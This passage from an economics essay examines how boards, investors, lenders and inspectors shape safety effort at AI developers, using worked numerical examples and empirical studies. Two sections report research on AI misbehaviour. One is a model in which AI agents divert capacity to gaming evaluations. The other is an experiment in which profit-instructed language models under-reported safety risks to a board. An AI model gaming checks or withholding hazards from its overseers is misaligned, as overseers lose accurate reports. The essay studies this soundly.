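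Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 80 and searching has the same cost as effort in the release example. The manager then finds the good projects 80% of the time if the principal is never informed, 64% if she is informed one time in five, and 40% if she is informed half the time.

Whether this hurts the principal depends on how far the two sides agree. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her and the manager's is worth 90 to her on average. If she knows nothing, she can expect 72. If she is informed one time in five, she can expect 66, because she discourages more good ideas than she replaces. She must be informed more than about 61% of the time to do better than if she knew nothing, even without counting the effort of learning. But if the manager's favourite is worth only 50 to her, she can expect 40 if she knows nothing and about 46 if she is informed one time in five.

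Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call it a paradox that a principal might encourage an agent to learn more by staying uninformed, since the principal's ignorance makes its commitment not to intervene credible. Aghion and Tirole similarly find that, in their model, a firm always does best to give each superior more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because subordinates would find it hard to believe a promise of light supervision from a superior with time to spare.

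Applying that advice directly to an AI developer would be reckless. The model measures the value of projects to a principal who can also lose from them, but a board that overlooks a dangerous release may harm people outside the agreement. The result is also hard to check. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that this count misses projects that subordinates never propose because they expect a refusal. A safety committee may therefore rarely block anything because the manager has stopped proposing unusual projects.

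### Which safety work needs initiative?

Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling, and closer checking makes the agent behave better. Their model applies when someone must first discover what would be good to do.

Safety work at an AI developer includes both known duties and work that takes initiative. The known duties include running an agreed test, restricting access to a model's files and reporting an incident on time. An inspector can recognise when a manager has skipped one of these, so a stronger threat of intervention should make the manager more careful. Looking for a danger that no test covers, or inventing a cheaper way to make models reliable, takes initiative. If a developer expects a regulator to insist on its standard checklist whatever the developer proposes,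 it has little reason to look for a better method. Likewise, a company's own safety researchers may stop suggesting experiments if a committee always substitutes its own.

Even for inventive work, the argument holds only if the manager wants the results. In the model, he searches because his favourite project brings him a private benefit. A manager who gains nothing from a better safety technique has no initiative that the threat of intervention could reduce, and removing the threat will not create any.

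Freedom can also reduce the manager's effort if he already has an attractive alternative that would harm others, as a referee of Aghion and Tirole's paper objected. Suppose that besides the unknown projects, the manager knows from the start about one that is worth 60 to him and bad for the principal. Releasing a new model quickly with little testing might be such a project. With complete freedom, he can always fall back on it, so finding his favourite project gains him only 20 instead of 80, and he searches with an effort of 0.2. If the principal is informed one time in five and would never approve the quick release, the manager searches with an effort of 0.64. Aghion and Tirole accept the point and reply that the best contract would rule out the harmful project in advance, or include a veto for use if its dangers become clear only later.

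This reply supports letting an outside committee block dangerous releases but not choose the developer's research projects. Such a committee removes the easy alternative and leaves the manager most of his reasons to look for a better one. In the model, outsiders' power to replace his favourite project with their own does more to make his search pointless than their power to refuse it.

A veto can even draw out information. In a variant that Aghion and Tirole describe in a footnote, one project would cause the principal a loss, but she doesn't know which. If the manager can prove what he knows, she can refuse to approve any project until he shows that it isn't the harmful one. She doesn't need to be able to rank the projects herself. A safety committee could likewise put the burden of proof on the developer, but evidence about an AI model is rarely proof, so the committee would often have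 to settle for a persuasive argument.

Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a superior who deals with many subordinates over a long period could keep her formal powers and still preserve initiative by building a reputation for overruling them only on important matters. She would sometimes have to accept decisions she disagreed with, because frequent small corrections would do more harm by discouraging initiative than the bad decisions would. Another arrangement lets a subordinate start without permission but makes stopping him later so damaging to the superior that she intervenes only if the stakes are large. This would be a poor arrangement for releases that nobody can reverse, but it might suit decisions about which research to pursue.

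Evidence for all this is thin, even outside AI. The theory predicts that companies will delegate innovative changes more often than changes they can copy from others, but Aghion and Tirole call the support for this weak.

### What managers keep from a strict board

An outside party's power to intervene also affects how much managers tell it. In an extension of their model, Aghion and Tirole let the manager decide whether to share something that would make the principal's own investigation easier. A manager whom nobody can overrule never loses by sharing. A manager who can be overruled shares only if the value to him of the principal's favourite project, as a fraction of the value of his own favourite, exceeds his chance of finding his own favourite. If that chance is 64%, he shares only if the principal's favourite is worth more than 64% as much to him as his own. Well-informed managers,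 who have the most to tell, are therefore the least willing to share.

Adams and Ferreira (2005, published in 2007) model a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. If he tells the board what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board can then monitor him more closely. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so he may not want to confide in it, and shareholders can do better with a board friendly to management. In *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?*, Adams and Ferreira (2009) add that his ownership stake and his private benefits have opposite effects on his willingness to share information. Presumably a stake makes good advice worth more to him, while private benefits make him more afraid of losing control.

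Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, extend the idea to dismissal and to executives who can consult AI. In their model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and tries to judge it. If she can't, she can ask the board, whose advice is usually good. But asking reveals that she could not manage alone, and a strict board will replace her. She asks only if

*a × w ≥ π × J*,

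where *a* is the chance that the board's advice works, *w* is her bonus if the deal succeeds, *π* is the chance that the board turns out to be strict, and *J* is what keeping her job is worth to her. The values that Ferreira and Li use in their diagrams, scaled up to whole numbers, are 0.6 for *a*, 40 for *w* and 48 for *J*. The board's help is then worth 24 to her, so she will ask as long as *π* is no more than 0.5. A board that was certain to be strict would never hear about her difficulties and could neither help nor replace her.

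Now suppose she can privately ask an AI system, which solves one in five of the problems she cannot. Asking the board instead of the AI raises her chance of success by only 0.4, which is worth 16, so *π* has to fall to about 0.33. The company also pays her a smaller bonus, about 33, because she needs less pay to motivate her when her job is more secure. The smaller bonus reduces the value of the board's help again, so *π* falls further, to about 0.28. The company then keeps more weak chief executives, which lowers its value.

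Giving the directors AI tools partly offsets this. Ferreira and Li find that the tools restore strict monitoring only if AI improves the directors' abilities much more than the chief executive's. When AI makes the chief executive better at her own work, instead of solving problems for her, the company gains overall, but the best board still becomes friendlier.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Ferreira and Li cite work by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, who found that people with an AI answer available largely stopped saying that they did not know. They answered far more questions, got a smaller share of their answers right and became more confident. The participants were not executives reporting to a board, but a manager who no longer notices that he needs help will not ask the board for it, whatever powers the board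 has.

The theory fits AI developers in that their executives can consult very capable models privately and at almost no cost, but it fits less well in other respects. Ferreira and Li's board exists to raise shareholder value, and its friendliness is useful only because its advice is better than the AI system's. If AI systems became better advisers than directors, chief executives would stop consulting the board, and it would gain nothing by being lenient. A safety committee also differs from this board because it mainly monitors executives and may have little advice to offer. It would then have less to lose by being strict, although it would have to get its information elsewhere.

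*Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) reaches a different answer about the best board, using a model of investment decisions. If the board cannot commit in advance to rules for how it will treat what the chief executive tells it, and the chief executive knows much more than it does, the best board leans towards the chief executive. If it can commit, the best board may lean against the chief executive. A committee that could commit to such rules might therefore be hostile to risky releases and still hear about problems from managers.

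Companies can also compensate a manager for being honest. Ferreira and Li's case for a friendly board depends on a limit to severance pay, which they justify by citing American tax rules and the guidelines of firms that advise shareholders on how to vote. Without the limit, the company could have a fully strict board and pay a weak chief executive for what she loses by being honest, as long as replacing her is worth more to the company than the job is to her. In the numerical example, with the bonus held at 40, a payment of 24 on dismissal would be enough. The safety equivalent would be to treat a manager who reports a hazard much more gently than one who hides it, because an outside party that punishes both equally gives managers no reason to come forward.

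Another solution is to rely less on the manager's willingness to talk. A committee can hear directly from safety staff, send its own people into meetings or have outside testers examine the models. A company could also keep its advisers separate from the people who can dismiss the chief executive. These measures make a strict committee less dependent on one person's candour, but they don't remove the problem, because staff may fear their manager and testers may not know what to look for. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it complained that he had not been consistently candid with it, though that does not show that the board's power over him caused any lack of candour.

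### Resentment of control

People may also work less hard for someone who does not trust them. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in a laboratory game between an agent and a principal. The agent chose how much to do for the principal, at a cost to himself. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum amount or leave him free. If agents cared only about money, a minimum could not hurt the principal, because it would rule out only the lowest choices.

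Most agents instead did less when the principal imposed a minimum. When asked about the minimum, most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. Falk and Kosfeld's earlier version, *Distrust* (2004), reports that most principals set no minimum and trusted the agents to perform well voluntarily.

The effect on the principal's earnings depended on the size of the minimum, but did not move steadily in one direction as the minimum rose. Suppose, as an invented example, that seven of ten agents would freely give 30 and the other three nothing, for a total of 210. If a minimum of 5 offends the willing agents so much that they give only 15, and the other three give 5, the total falls to 120. If the minimum is 25 and everyone gives exactly that, the total is 250. To raise earnings, a minimum has to get enough from the unwilling agents to make up for what the willing ones hold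 back.

Later experiments have given mixed results. Some have reproduced the drop in performance, including one that divided participants into groups with different identities. In a replication that largely conflicted with the original, the hidden costs were mostly small, although they outweighed the benefits of control when participants received a flat fee that did not depend on the game. In another experiment, between two sides with an informal agreement, the hidden cost disappeared if the minimum applied to both. People's reactions therefore seem to depend on the circumstances of the control, and there is no fixed reduction in effort that applies to every intervention right.

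Suppose the manager in the release example also cares about safety for his own reasons. He bears a harm of 20 in money and reputation, and his conscience adds another 20, so *L* is 40. Without oversight, he chooses an effort of 0.4. If a committee that catches a quarter of hazardous models completely destroyed his sense of responsibility, *L* would fall to 20 and he would choose 0.3. A committee that caught half would bring his effort back to 0.4, even with *L* at 20. Hazardous releases would fall from 60% to about 53% with the weaker committee and to 30% with the stronger one, because the committee blocks some models itself.

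Oversight would probably not offend a chief executive this much. Chief executives are used to having directors, auditors and lenders check their work, and a great deal of money depends on their decisions, whereas the people in the experiments were playing a short game. Resentment may be a greater problem among safety staff, who often do more than their contracts require and may take new inspections as an accusation. A rule that applies to every developer should cause less resentment than a special check on one company, because it does not imply that the company is less trustworthy than others.

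## What changes when the outside party wants profit?

In the release example so far, the outside party has blocked models in order to prevent harm. Investors and lenders can also intervene in a developer, but they mostly do so to protect their money. Whether they make the manager more careful depends on what they gain or lose from a release, and that depends largely on the kind of financial claim they hold. (An evaluator that sells its services to the developer has a different profit motive, because it wants more work from the same customer.)

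### Why lenders intervene and shareholders don't

However well a company does, a lender gets no more than it owes him, and if it collapses he may get nothing. Shareholders keep whatever remains after the company pays its debts, and limited liability caps their losses. Dewatripont and Tirole (1994), in *A Theory of Debt and Equity*, show that these payoffs determine whether an investor wants to intervene in management.

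In this theory, intervening typically means reducing risk, for example by closing a project or shrinking the company. Lenders tend to favour this because they would share the losses from carrying on but not the gains. Shareholders and the manager tend to prefer carrying on. This would explain why shareholders interfere so little, and why they and managers often want the same policies.

A company can use both shareholders and lenders to discipline its manager. Shareholders stay in control while results are good and lenders take over when results are bad, so the manager works hard to keep the lenders out. The lenders' harshness strengthens this incentive, because he would fear them less if they always did what was best for the company as a whole.

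This arrangement would do little for AI safety, because lenders step in when the developer is in financial trouble, and a developer that neglects safety may sell well until it has an accident. Lenders are also not always the best people to hold the power to punish. According to *The Disciplinary Role of Debt and Equity Contracts*, investors should use whichever punishment costs them least, and if that is replacing the manager, shareholders should have control from the start.

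### Who wants a risky release?

Suppose a developer has assets of 50 and owes lenders 40. Releasing a risky model would add 30 to its assets with probability 0.7. With probability 0.3, the model would cause harm of 500, and the developer would pay the victims everything it has, leaving them 450 short. The table shows each group's expected outcome.

| Group | If the developer holds back | If it releases | Difference |
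|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 10 | 28 | +18 |
| Lenders | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Victims | 0 | −135 | −135 |
| Everyone together | 50 | −79 | −129 |

Shareholders want the release because it gives them a 70% chance of owning 40 (80 minus the debt), and they risk only the 10 they have now. Lenders and the public would block it.

However, the lenders care only about their 40, not about protecting the public. They would object just as much if the accident bankrupted the company but harmed nobody. They would also block a release with a 2% chance of disaster, which would be worth 19.4 to everyone together, because it would lower their expected repayment from 40 to 39.2. The release benefits society as long as the chance of disaster is below about 5.7%, while shareholders would accept any chance up to 75%.

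Lenders who can renegotiate may also drop their objection for a price. At the original 30% risk, the shareholders could promise them about 57 instead of 40 if the release succeeds. The lenders could then expect 40, as before, and the shareholders could expect 16, which is still more than 10. The two groups have a combined gain of 6 to share because most of the harm from the release falls on people outside the negotiation. A lender's veto therefore protects the public only when shareholders cannot easily pay the lender to waive it.

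The shareholders would be biased even without debt, but debt makes the bias worse. If the developer owed nothing, its owners would still release, because they would expect 56 from releasing and 50 from holding back. They would hold back only if the company had assets of more than 70. With the debt of 40, it would need more than 110. A richer company has more to lose, so limited liability shields its owners from less of the harm.

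Tirole (2000), in *Corporate Governance*, accepts that investor control biases decisions, and discusses several ways to protect everyone else. Lenders can write covenants, clauses that forbid certain actions. Some people can leave when a company treats them badly, and others can hold a claim whose value doesn't depend on its decisions. The law can also widen managers' duties. The possible victims of an AI accident have no contract to put a covenant in, and many could not leave.

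Economists usually defend shareholder control by assuming, often without saying so, that strong contracts or laws already protect workers, customers and neighbours. Tirole points out that nobody has worked out this argument in detail. The argument is least convincing where the law is weakest, and few laws yet let anyone stop the release of an AI model.

### Investors who punish delay

Safety work takes time and money, and investors may punish a manager for spending either. Suppose that each unit of safety effort in the release example adds *r* to the probability that investors impose a sanction costing the manager *G*. The sanction might be a smaller bonus, dismissal or a failed funding round. With no safety committee, his expected payoff is

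*B − (1 − e)·L − r·e·G − c·e²/2*,

and he chooses

*e = (L − rG) / c*.

With *L* = 20, *r* = 0.5, *G* = 20 and *c* = 100, his effort halves from 0.2 to 0.1, and the chance of a hazardous release rises from 80% to 90%. If the sanction cost him 40, he would make no effort.

The investors would rarely carry out this threat. At an effort of 0.1, they impose the sanction only 5% of the time, because the manager has already cut the work that would have provoked them. A developer may therefore be under strong pressure even if its investors have never punished anyone for a delay.

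A safety committee can offset the pressure from impatient investors. If it catches half of the hazardous models and imposes no penalty, the manager chooses an effort of 0.3, compared with 0.4 if the investors were patient. A penalty of 20 for each blocked model would bring his effort back to 0.4. Giving a committee a veto while impatient investors keep their power therefore raises effort, but by less than the committee's formal powers would suggest.

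Investors can also discourage safety work without objecting to it, by declining to fund a project. In Tirole's model, an entrepreneur must keep enough of the profit to have a reason to run the project well, and investors can receive only the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs 100 and brings in 200 if it succeeds. It succeeds 75% of the time if she works properly and 25% of the time if she neglects it, and neglecting it is worth 40 to her. She must receive at least 80 from a success, so that raising the chance of success by 50 percentage points is worth as much to her as neglecting the project. Investors can then expect at most 90 (75% of the remaining 120), so she must put in at least 10 herself to get it funded, even though the project's expected revenue, when she works properly, exceeds its cost by 50.

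If the entrepreneur adds safety work that costs 15 and protects only outsiders, the project is still worth 35 more than it costs, but she has to put in 25 of her own money. If she has only 20, she can get funding only by leaving out the safety work. This problem should be most serious for young developers that need a lot of outside money, and less serious for those that could pay for safety out of their own revenue.

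### When owners want more safety than managers do

Profit-seeking owners sometimes prefer caution to speed. An accident can drive away customers, ruin a brand and eliminate years of future revenue, and the owners may lose much more from this than the manager does. In the release example, the manager loses 20 from a hazardous release and chooses an effort of 0.2. If the owners would lose 60 and also bore the cost of the effort, they would want 0.6. This is three times the manager's choice, but still below the 0.8 that would be best if the total harm were 80.

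Such owners could increase *L*, and so raise safety effort, by threatening to dismiss the chief executive after a hazardous release. They could also stop a reckless project. Tirole notes that managers may take too much risk when their jobs are already in danger, and that one role of an active investor is to turn down projects that would lose money. Shareholders might therefore be more cautious than a chief executive who hopes a rushed release will save his job.

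The strength of this argument depends on how much of the company's value would survive a delay. With assets of 120 and the debt of 40, the shareholders in the earlier example would hold back, because their stake is worth 80 now and a release would bring them an expected 77. But if a delay let rivals take 5 of the company's value, holding back would leave the shareholders with 75, and they would release. A developer can therefore be very valuable and still gamble, if most of its value depends on staying ahead of its competitors.

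The argument also holds only if owners know about the risk and expect customers to notice an accident, so it is stronger for everyday failures than for rare catastrophes. Studies of private equity takeovers and of nuclear plants that changed owners give some evidence about which motive has more effect in other industries.

### Owners who also own the victims

An investor with shares in hundreds of companies may care about harm that one of them does to the others. Suppose an investor owns 2% of the developer in the example with assets of 50. The release raises the expected value of the developer's shares by 18, so she gains 0.36. The expected harm that the developer cannot compensate is 135. If all of it fell on companies of which she also owned 2%, she would lose 2.70 and want to stop the release.

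If only a tenth of that harm fell on companies in her portfolio, she would lose 0.27 and would support the release. She would stop supporting it if the fraction exceeded about 13%. A cyberattack that disrupted many businesses could easily pass that level. Deaths, damage to public institutions and harm to people in countries with small stock markets would mostly not show up in her portfolio. The calculation also would not properly account for a disaster bad enough to make money worthless.

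She would also have to act on it, and small shareholders tend to leave that to one another. A survey of corporate governance by Becht and colleagues treats this collective action problem as central. It also describes a dilemma for lawmakers, since rules that restrain large shareholders may protect small ones but give managers more freedom. Very large fund managers are the obvious candidates to overcome the collective action problem. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 leading listed companies.

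Bostrom also points out that investors can buy shares in every developer that might win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could transform the economy and society. An investor who did would have less reason to punish one developer for a delay that merely sent its customers to another. In the release example, *G* would be smaller. She would still lose if a delay helped a developer whose shares she could not buy, or if the whole industry slowed down.

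### What the market-discipline model shows

Investors who each own one company have no such reason to think about the others. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026) includes this problem in a model of a whole economy. The "market discipline" in the title refers to the influence of market prices on AI agents working inside companies. The model doesn't cover investors disciplining managers.

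Each company gives some computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the real problem. The agent values the company's expected profit but also its own score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this and cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity. Diverting capacity also raises the chance of a common disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. The agent diverts capacity until

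*m × (profit from a little more useful work) = (score from a little more diversion)*,

where *m* is the fraction of profit that people expect to keep after allowing for the disaster. For example, a 20% chance of losing half of all income makes *m* equal to 0.9.

Falling wages restrain diversion. When many agents divert capacity, companies have a smaller amount of useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. But the extra diversion also makes the disaster more likely, which lowers *m* and makes profit less attractive to the agents compared with the score.

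Pinter proves that the economy always has at least one equilibrium, and only one if the effect of diversion on the disaster is weak enough. If that effect is strong, there may be several. In one illustration, the agents could settle at diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending only on what they expect other agents to do.

The result closest to ownership is about investment. Each owner allows for a possible disaster but treats its probability as fixed, because one company barely affects it. In a much simpler invented example, 100 companies each earn 10. One of them can earn 1 more by adding capacity, but this raises the chance that all 100 lose everything by 0.2 percentage points. Its owner goes ahead because the extra risk reduces the company's expected earnings by only about 0.02. Someone who owned all 100 would refuse, since the expected loss across the companies is about 2.

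In Pinter's model, the owners together install too much AI capacity for much the same reason, and also because they overlook how their expansion raises wages and so encourages diversion. A small coordinated cut would leave people better off. The proof assumes that some diversion is already taking place and that the feedback through the disaster is moderate. In a numerical example, the owners install 1 unit when about 0.86 would be best.

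The conclusion can change when there is a second industry. In Pinter's example of an economy that combines software with devices, more AI capacity in the device industry makes software scarcer and more valuable. Software agents then return to useful work, sometimes enough to reduce total diversion. Private owners in the example invest too little in one of the industries, so a tax on AI capacity would do harm there and help in the other.

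In an extended version of the model, owners can pay for checks on their agents, such as hidden tests. More checking does not always help if capacity stays the same. When every company checks more, useful output and wages rise, and higher wages make useful AI work less profitable. But moving a little money from new capacity to checking leaves people better off, because diversion falls and useful output does not.

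These results depend on the AI agents' objectives. Prices restrain the agents only because they place some value on their company's profit, and an agent that cared only about its score would ignore wages. The feedback through the disaster also requires that a disaster reduce the score by a smaller proportion than it reduces profit. If it reduced both by the same proportion, the feedback would disappear.

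Nobody has measured these preferences. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers. The models' central estimates imply a single equilibrium in which agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and the yearly chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Pinter acknowledges that the low diversion comes mostly from the answers themselves, so it is not evidence that markets are restraining AI agents.

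### Would broader ownership help?

Bostrom proposes that people and governments all over the world, including those of rival powers, should be able to buy shares in the leading AI developers. His main reasons are that property rights are familiar and fairly robust, that wide ownership would spread the gains, and that the arrangement is close enough to the present one to be practical. Wide ownership could also affect safety effort by easing competition between countries, since a government that already owned part of an American developer might feel less need to race against it. Bostrom expects this effect to be small at present.

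He leaves most safety rules to governments. The host country could stop a developer from selling an unsafe product, or halt work on more advanced models until the developer met certain standards. He also expects shareholders to care about more than profit, because a product that transformed the world would affect their lives as well as their dividends. But if several developers were competing and one held back a harmful product, another might sell one instead.

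One part of the proposal may work against safety. Bostrom wants influential people to own shares so that they will oppose any government attempt to seize the company. The same people would probably oppose a safety order that cut the value of their shares. Governments would still have the legal right to intervene but would face more resistance to using it, which would lower the manager's estimate of *p*.

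Selling shares to the public also exposes a developer to activist investors, who buy a stake to change how a company is run. Bostrom imagines a chief executive trying to explain to stock analysts why the company gave up billions in profit for an ethical reason. His suggestions for limiting this pressure include incorporating as a public benefit corporation, giving some shares many more votes than others (Anthropic has separate share classes), and placing a large stake with charities whose mission is to benefit humanity.

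### How much power do investors really have?

People who work on AI governance disagree about whether investors can push a developer into a release that its managers think is dangerous. A common explanation of the AI race is that they can, and that executives who know the risks must keep going or lose their funding. Over many years, this is plausible even if no investor ever gives an order, because companies that pursue profit raise money more easily and go bankrupt less often, so they make up a growing share of the industry.

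Sceptics reply that this pressure works only on average and over long periods. In the short run, investors often fail to stop a company from making disastrous decisions, as happened at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. AI developers may also have made themselves unusually independent of their investors. OpenAI told its investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", although this would probably have little effect in court unless the company's legal structure supported it.

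Investors may not need a formal right, though both sides of this argument tend to look for one. A developer that expects to raise more money has to consider how its treatment of current investors will look to future ones. A large partner can also offer jobs to the staff, as Microsoft did when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. In the release example, *G* can therefore be large even when investors have no vote. A charter that denies investors control removes some of the sanctions they could impose, but the developer still needs money and staff.

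The effect of a profit-seeking outside party probably varies by decision. Investors seldom know enough to judge whether a particular model is safe to release, but they can easily see that a product is late or that a rival has overtaken it.

### What a profit objective does to the board's information

Profit can also weaken oversight before anyone decides whether to intervene, by changing what a board hears. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested this in language models acting as assistants inside a company. The experiment matters for any board whose reports come partly from AI systems, though it did not study human managers.

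So's experiment consisted of 3,600 trials with eight models, each from a different company. Each model played a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer of cleaning products and reported to its finance chief and board. In every trial, the model read one of three documents, each containing an ambiguous safety signal and a reassuring explanation from one of the manufacturer's own experts. The first document described workplace accidents that had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, the second reported a cluster of near-misses on a single shift, and the third gave an eye-irritation score on the border between two hazard categories.

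Some prompts stated no objective. Others told the model that its main aim was to maximise profitability, but warned it against both raising routine matters and missing serious risks. Another version also described the consequences of each kind of mistake. No prompt told a model to play down a danger.

With no stated objective, the models recommended telling the board 74.4% of the time. This fell to 60.5% with the profit objective, and to 66.0% when the prompt also described the costs of both mistakes. With the plain profit objective, the models accepted the expert's reassurance and took no action 6.8 percentage points more often. They also rated the same dangers as less severe, although they acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of their written reasoning.

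The results give some support to the idea that profit and safety can favor the same choice. Without an instruction to pursue profit, 56% of the models' reasoning included a financial argument for telling the board, for example that a lawsuit would cost more than an investigation. The instruction reduced this to 46% and raised the proportion that used profit to dismiss the risk from 24% to 36%.

A follow-up with four models removed the warnings about mistakes, so the prompts differed only in the objective. A profit objective still increased dismissive answers by 8.3 points, while a safety objective changed them by only 0.6. The paper concludes that the models were not merely following instructions, because if they were, the safety objective should have made them more cautious. But the models may already have treated safety as part of the job, in which case the safety instruction added nothing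 new.

These results have several limitations. The company was fictional, and each model saw only one document at a time. The signals were ambiguous by design, so fewer reports to the board do not necessarily mean more mistakes. Every model reported the clear, serious hazards regardless of its objective. Three of the eight models barely responded to the profit instruction. One of So's five statistical methods put the probability of seeing an effect this large by chance at 6%, just above the usual 5% limit. In a small additional test, the most susceptible model's shift dropped from about 20 points to 3 when it did more reasoning before answering.

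A shift of this size would still matter to a committee that relied on such reports, though the committee would keep the same veto and might not notice any change. Suppose the committee in the release example catches half of all hazardous models, and its detection rate, *p*, falls in proportion to the reports it receives. Then *p* drops from 0.5 to about 0.41, the manager's effort falls from 0.4 to 0.36, and the chance of a hazardous release rises from 30% to about 38%.

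Adding safety to the profit objective may not prevent this. In the follow-up, an objective combining the two increased dismissive answers by 6.4 points, almost as much as profit alone, although that estimate was borderline statistically significant. A board would probably do better to insist that the AI systems preparing its safety reports have no profit objective.

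## What do inspections and changes of owner in other industries show?

Economists have studied inspectors and profit-seeking owners in factories, banks, nursing homes and nuclear plants, where failures are frequent enough to count. The best studies compare companies that differ mainly by chance, or follow companies through a change and compare them with similar ones that did not change. Inspections usually reduce harm in these industries, but often only slightly. Profit-seeking owners have made factories safer but have increased deaths in nursing homes. None of the studies covers an AI developer.

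### Do inspected workplaces become safer?

Inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so a simple comparison can make inspections look useless or even harmful. It can also make them look more effective than they are, because injuries usually fall after a bad year even without an inspection. Choosing workplaces at random avoids both problems, and California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries this way between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012, *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*) compared 409 of the randomly inspected companies with 409 uninspected ones in the same industries and regions.

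Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected companies relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine told Congress that the improvement lasted at least five years. The inspections did no detectable damage to the companies' sales, jobs or survival.

The researchers counted injuries from compensation claims because they didn't trust the companies' safety logs. An inspection often makes a company record injuries it used to leave out, so its log can show more injuries even as the workplace gets safer. AI developers may report more incidents for the same reason once a regulator starts checking their reports.

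The study's main weakness is its comparison group. Cal/OSHA picked the inspected companies at random, but the researchers did not have the list it picked from, so they had to find similar companies themselves. Some of those companies may have been on the list but never received their visit. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence as "moderate".

A later trial of inspections by OSHA, the federal agency, chose workplaces by lottery from 13,251 especially hazardous ones between 2001 and 2010. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports that serious injuries fell by 3% at the chosen workplaces over the year of the inspection and the next three. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so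 the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The 3% figure understates the effect of a visit, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of those not chosen. Dividing 3% by the 56-point gap in visit rates between the two groups gives a crude corrected estimate of about 5%. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates the effect of an inspection at 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years. The researchers committed in advance to the method behind the 3% estimate, so it is the safer starting point. The true effect of a visit is probably somewhere between these figures.

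Newer research also mostly finds fewer injuries at inspected workplaces. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, pooled twelve studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. The two most recent studies, one of them the federal trial, showed a risk only 11% lower. The twelve studies differ so much in their settings, methods and results that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular inspection programme, and most did not assign inspections at random.

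An inspection may also help because managers learn something they did not know. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared American plants that were fined after a surprise inspection with similar plants that were not fined. Plants with fines below $100 per worker went on to employ about 5% more people than the unfined plants and were about half as likely to close. Those with larger fines employed about 1% fewer people and were 70% more likely to close. The California study may therefore have found no job losses because gains at some companies offset losses at others.

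Watson's explanation is that small fines mostly concern hazards that are cheap to fix. To protect workers from lead, a company mostly has to wash contaminated clothing, and the average fine for a lead violation is $12 per worker. Protecting them from methylene chloride, a solvent, requires air filters and regular monitoring, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. Managers who overlook a cheap precaution can benefit when an inspector makes them take it. But inspectors do not fine plants at random, so the fined plants may have differed from the others in ways that Watson's matching missed.

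All these studies measure what happens after a visit or a fine. As Levine acknowledges, they do not measure how the threat of a visit affects companies that are never inspected. In the release example, this threat raises effort. Injuries could also fall because the inspector orders a guard for a dangerous machine, without the manager trying any harder.

### Why extra visits can achieve little

The benefit of an inspection depends on where the inspector goes. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the rate of inspection at one group of industrial plants, and required it to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied with pollution standards only slightly more often than the rest.

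Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, half get fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits achieved little. The regulator also had poor information about pollution, and better measurement would have cut emissions further.

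Suppose 10 out of 100 plants are heavy polluters. Twenty random visits would reach two of them on average. A regulator whose suspicions were right half the time could reach all ten with the same number of visits.

The American inspections were also random, but only among workplaces in dangerous industries or with high injury rates, which may partly explain why they did better. Even there, Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where they would do the most good.

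The effect of an inspection also depends on what inspectors check. California requires employers to have a programme for preventing injuries, and the research organisation RAND studied how Cal/OSHA enforced this rule. *What's so scary about I2P2*, a report on the study in the trade magazine ISHN, quotes its lead author, John Mendeloff. He thought the rule had a limited effect mainly because inspectors often only read the employer's document. When they looked further and found specific failures, such as untrained workers or uninvestigated injuries, injury rates fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Inspectors cited such failures in only about 5% of inspections. Some of the fall in injuries may have been a natural recovery, if inspectors found these failures mostly at companies that had just had a bad year.

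Companies may also improve only where they are being watched. One American study in Schubert and colleagues' review found that inspecting one of a company's sites did not necessarily make its other sites safer. In another, companies that had broken the rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. Similarly, the builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model neglects whatever the customer cannot measure.

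Higher penalties seem to improve safety, although the evidence is mixed. Several studies in the review found improvements with high penalties but not with low ones. Another linked fewer deaths to inspections and advisory visits, but not to higher average penalties.

### What happened when the bank examiners quit

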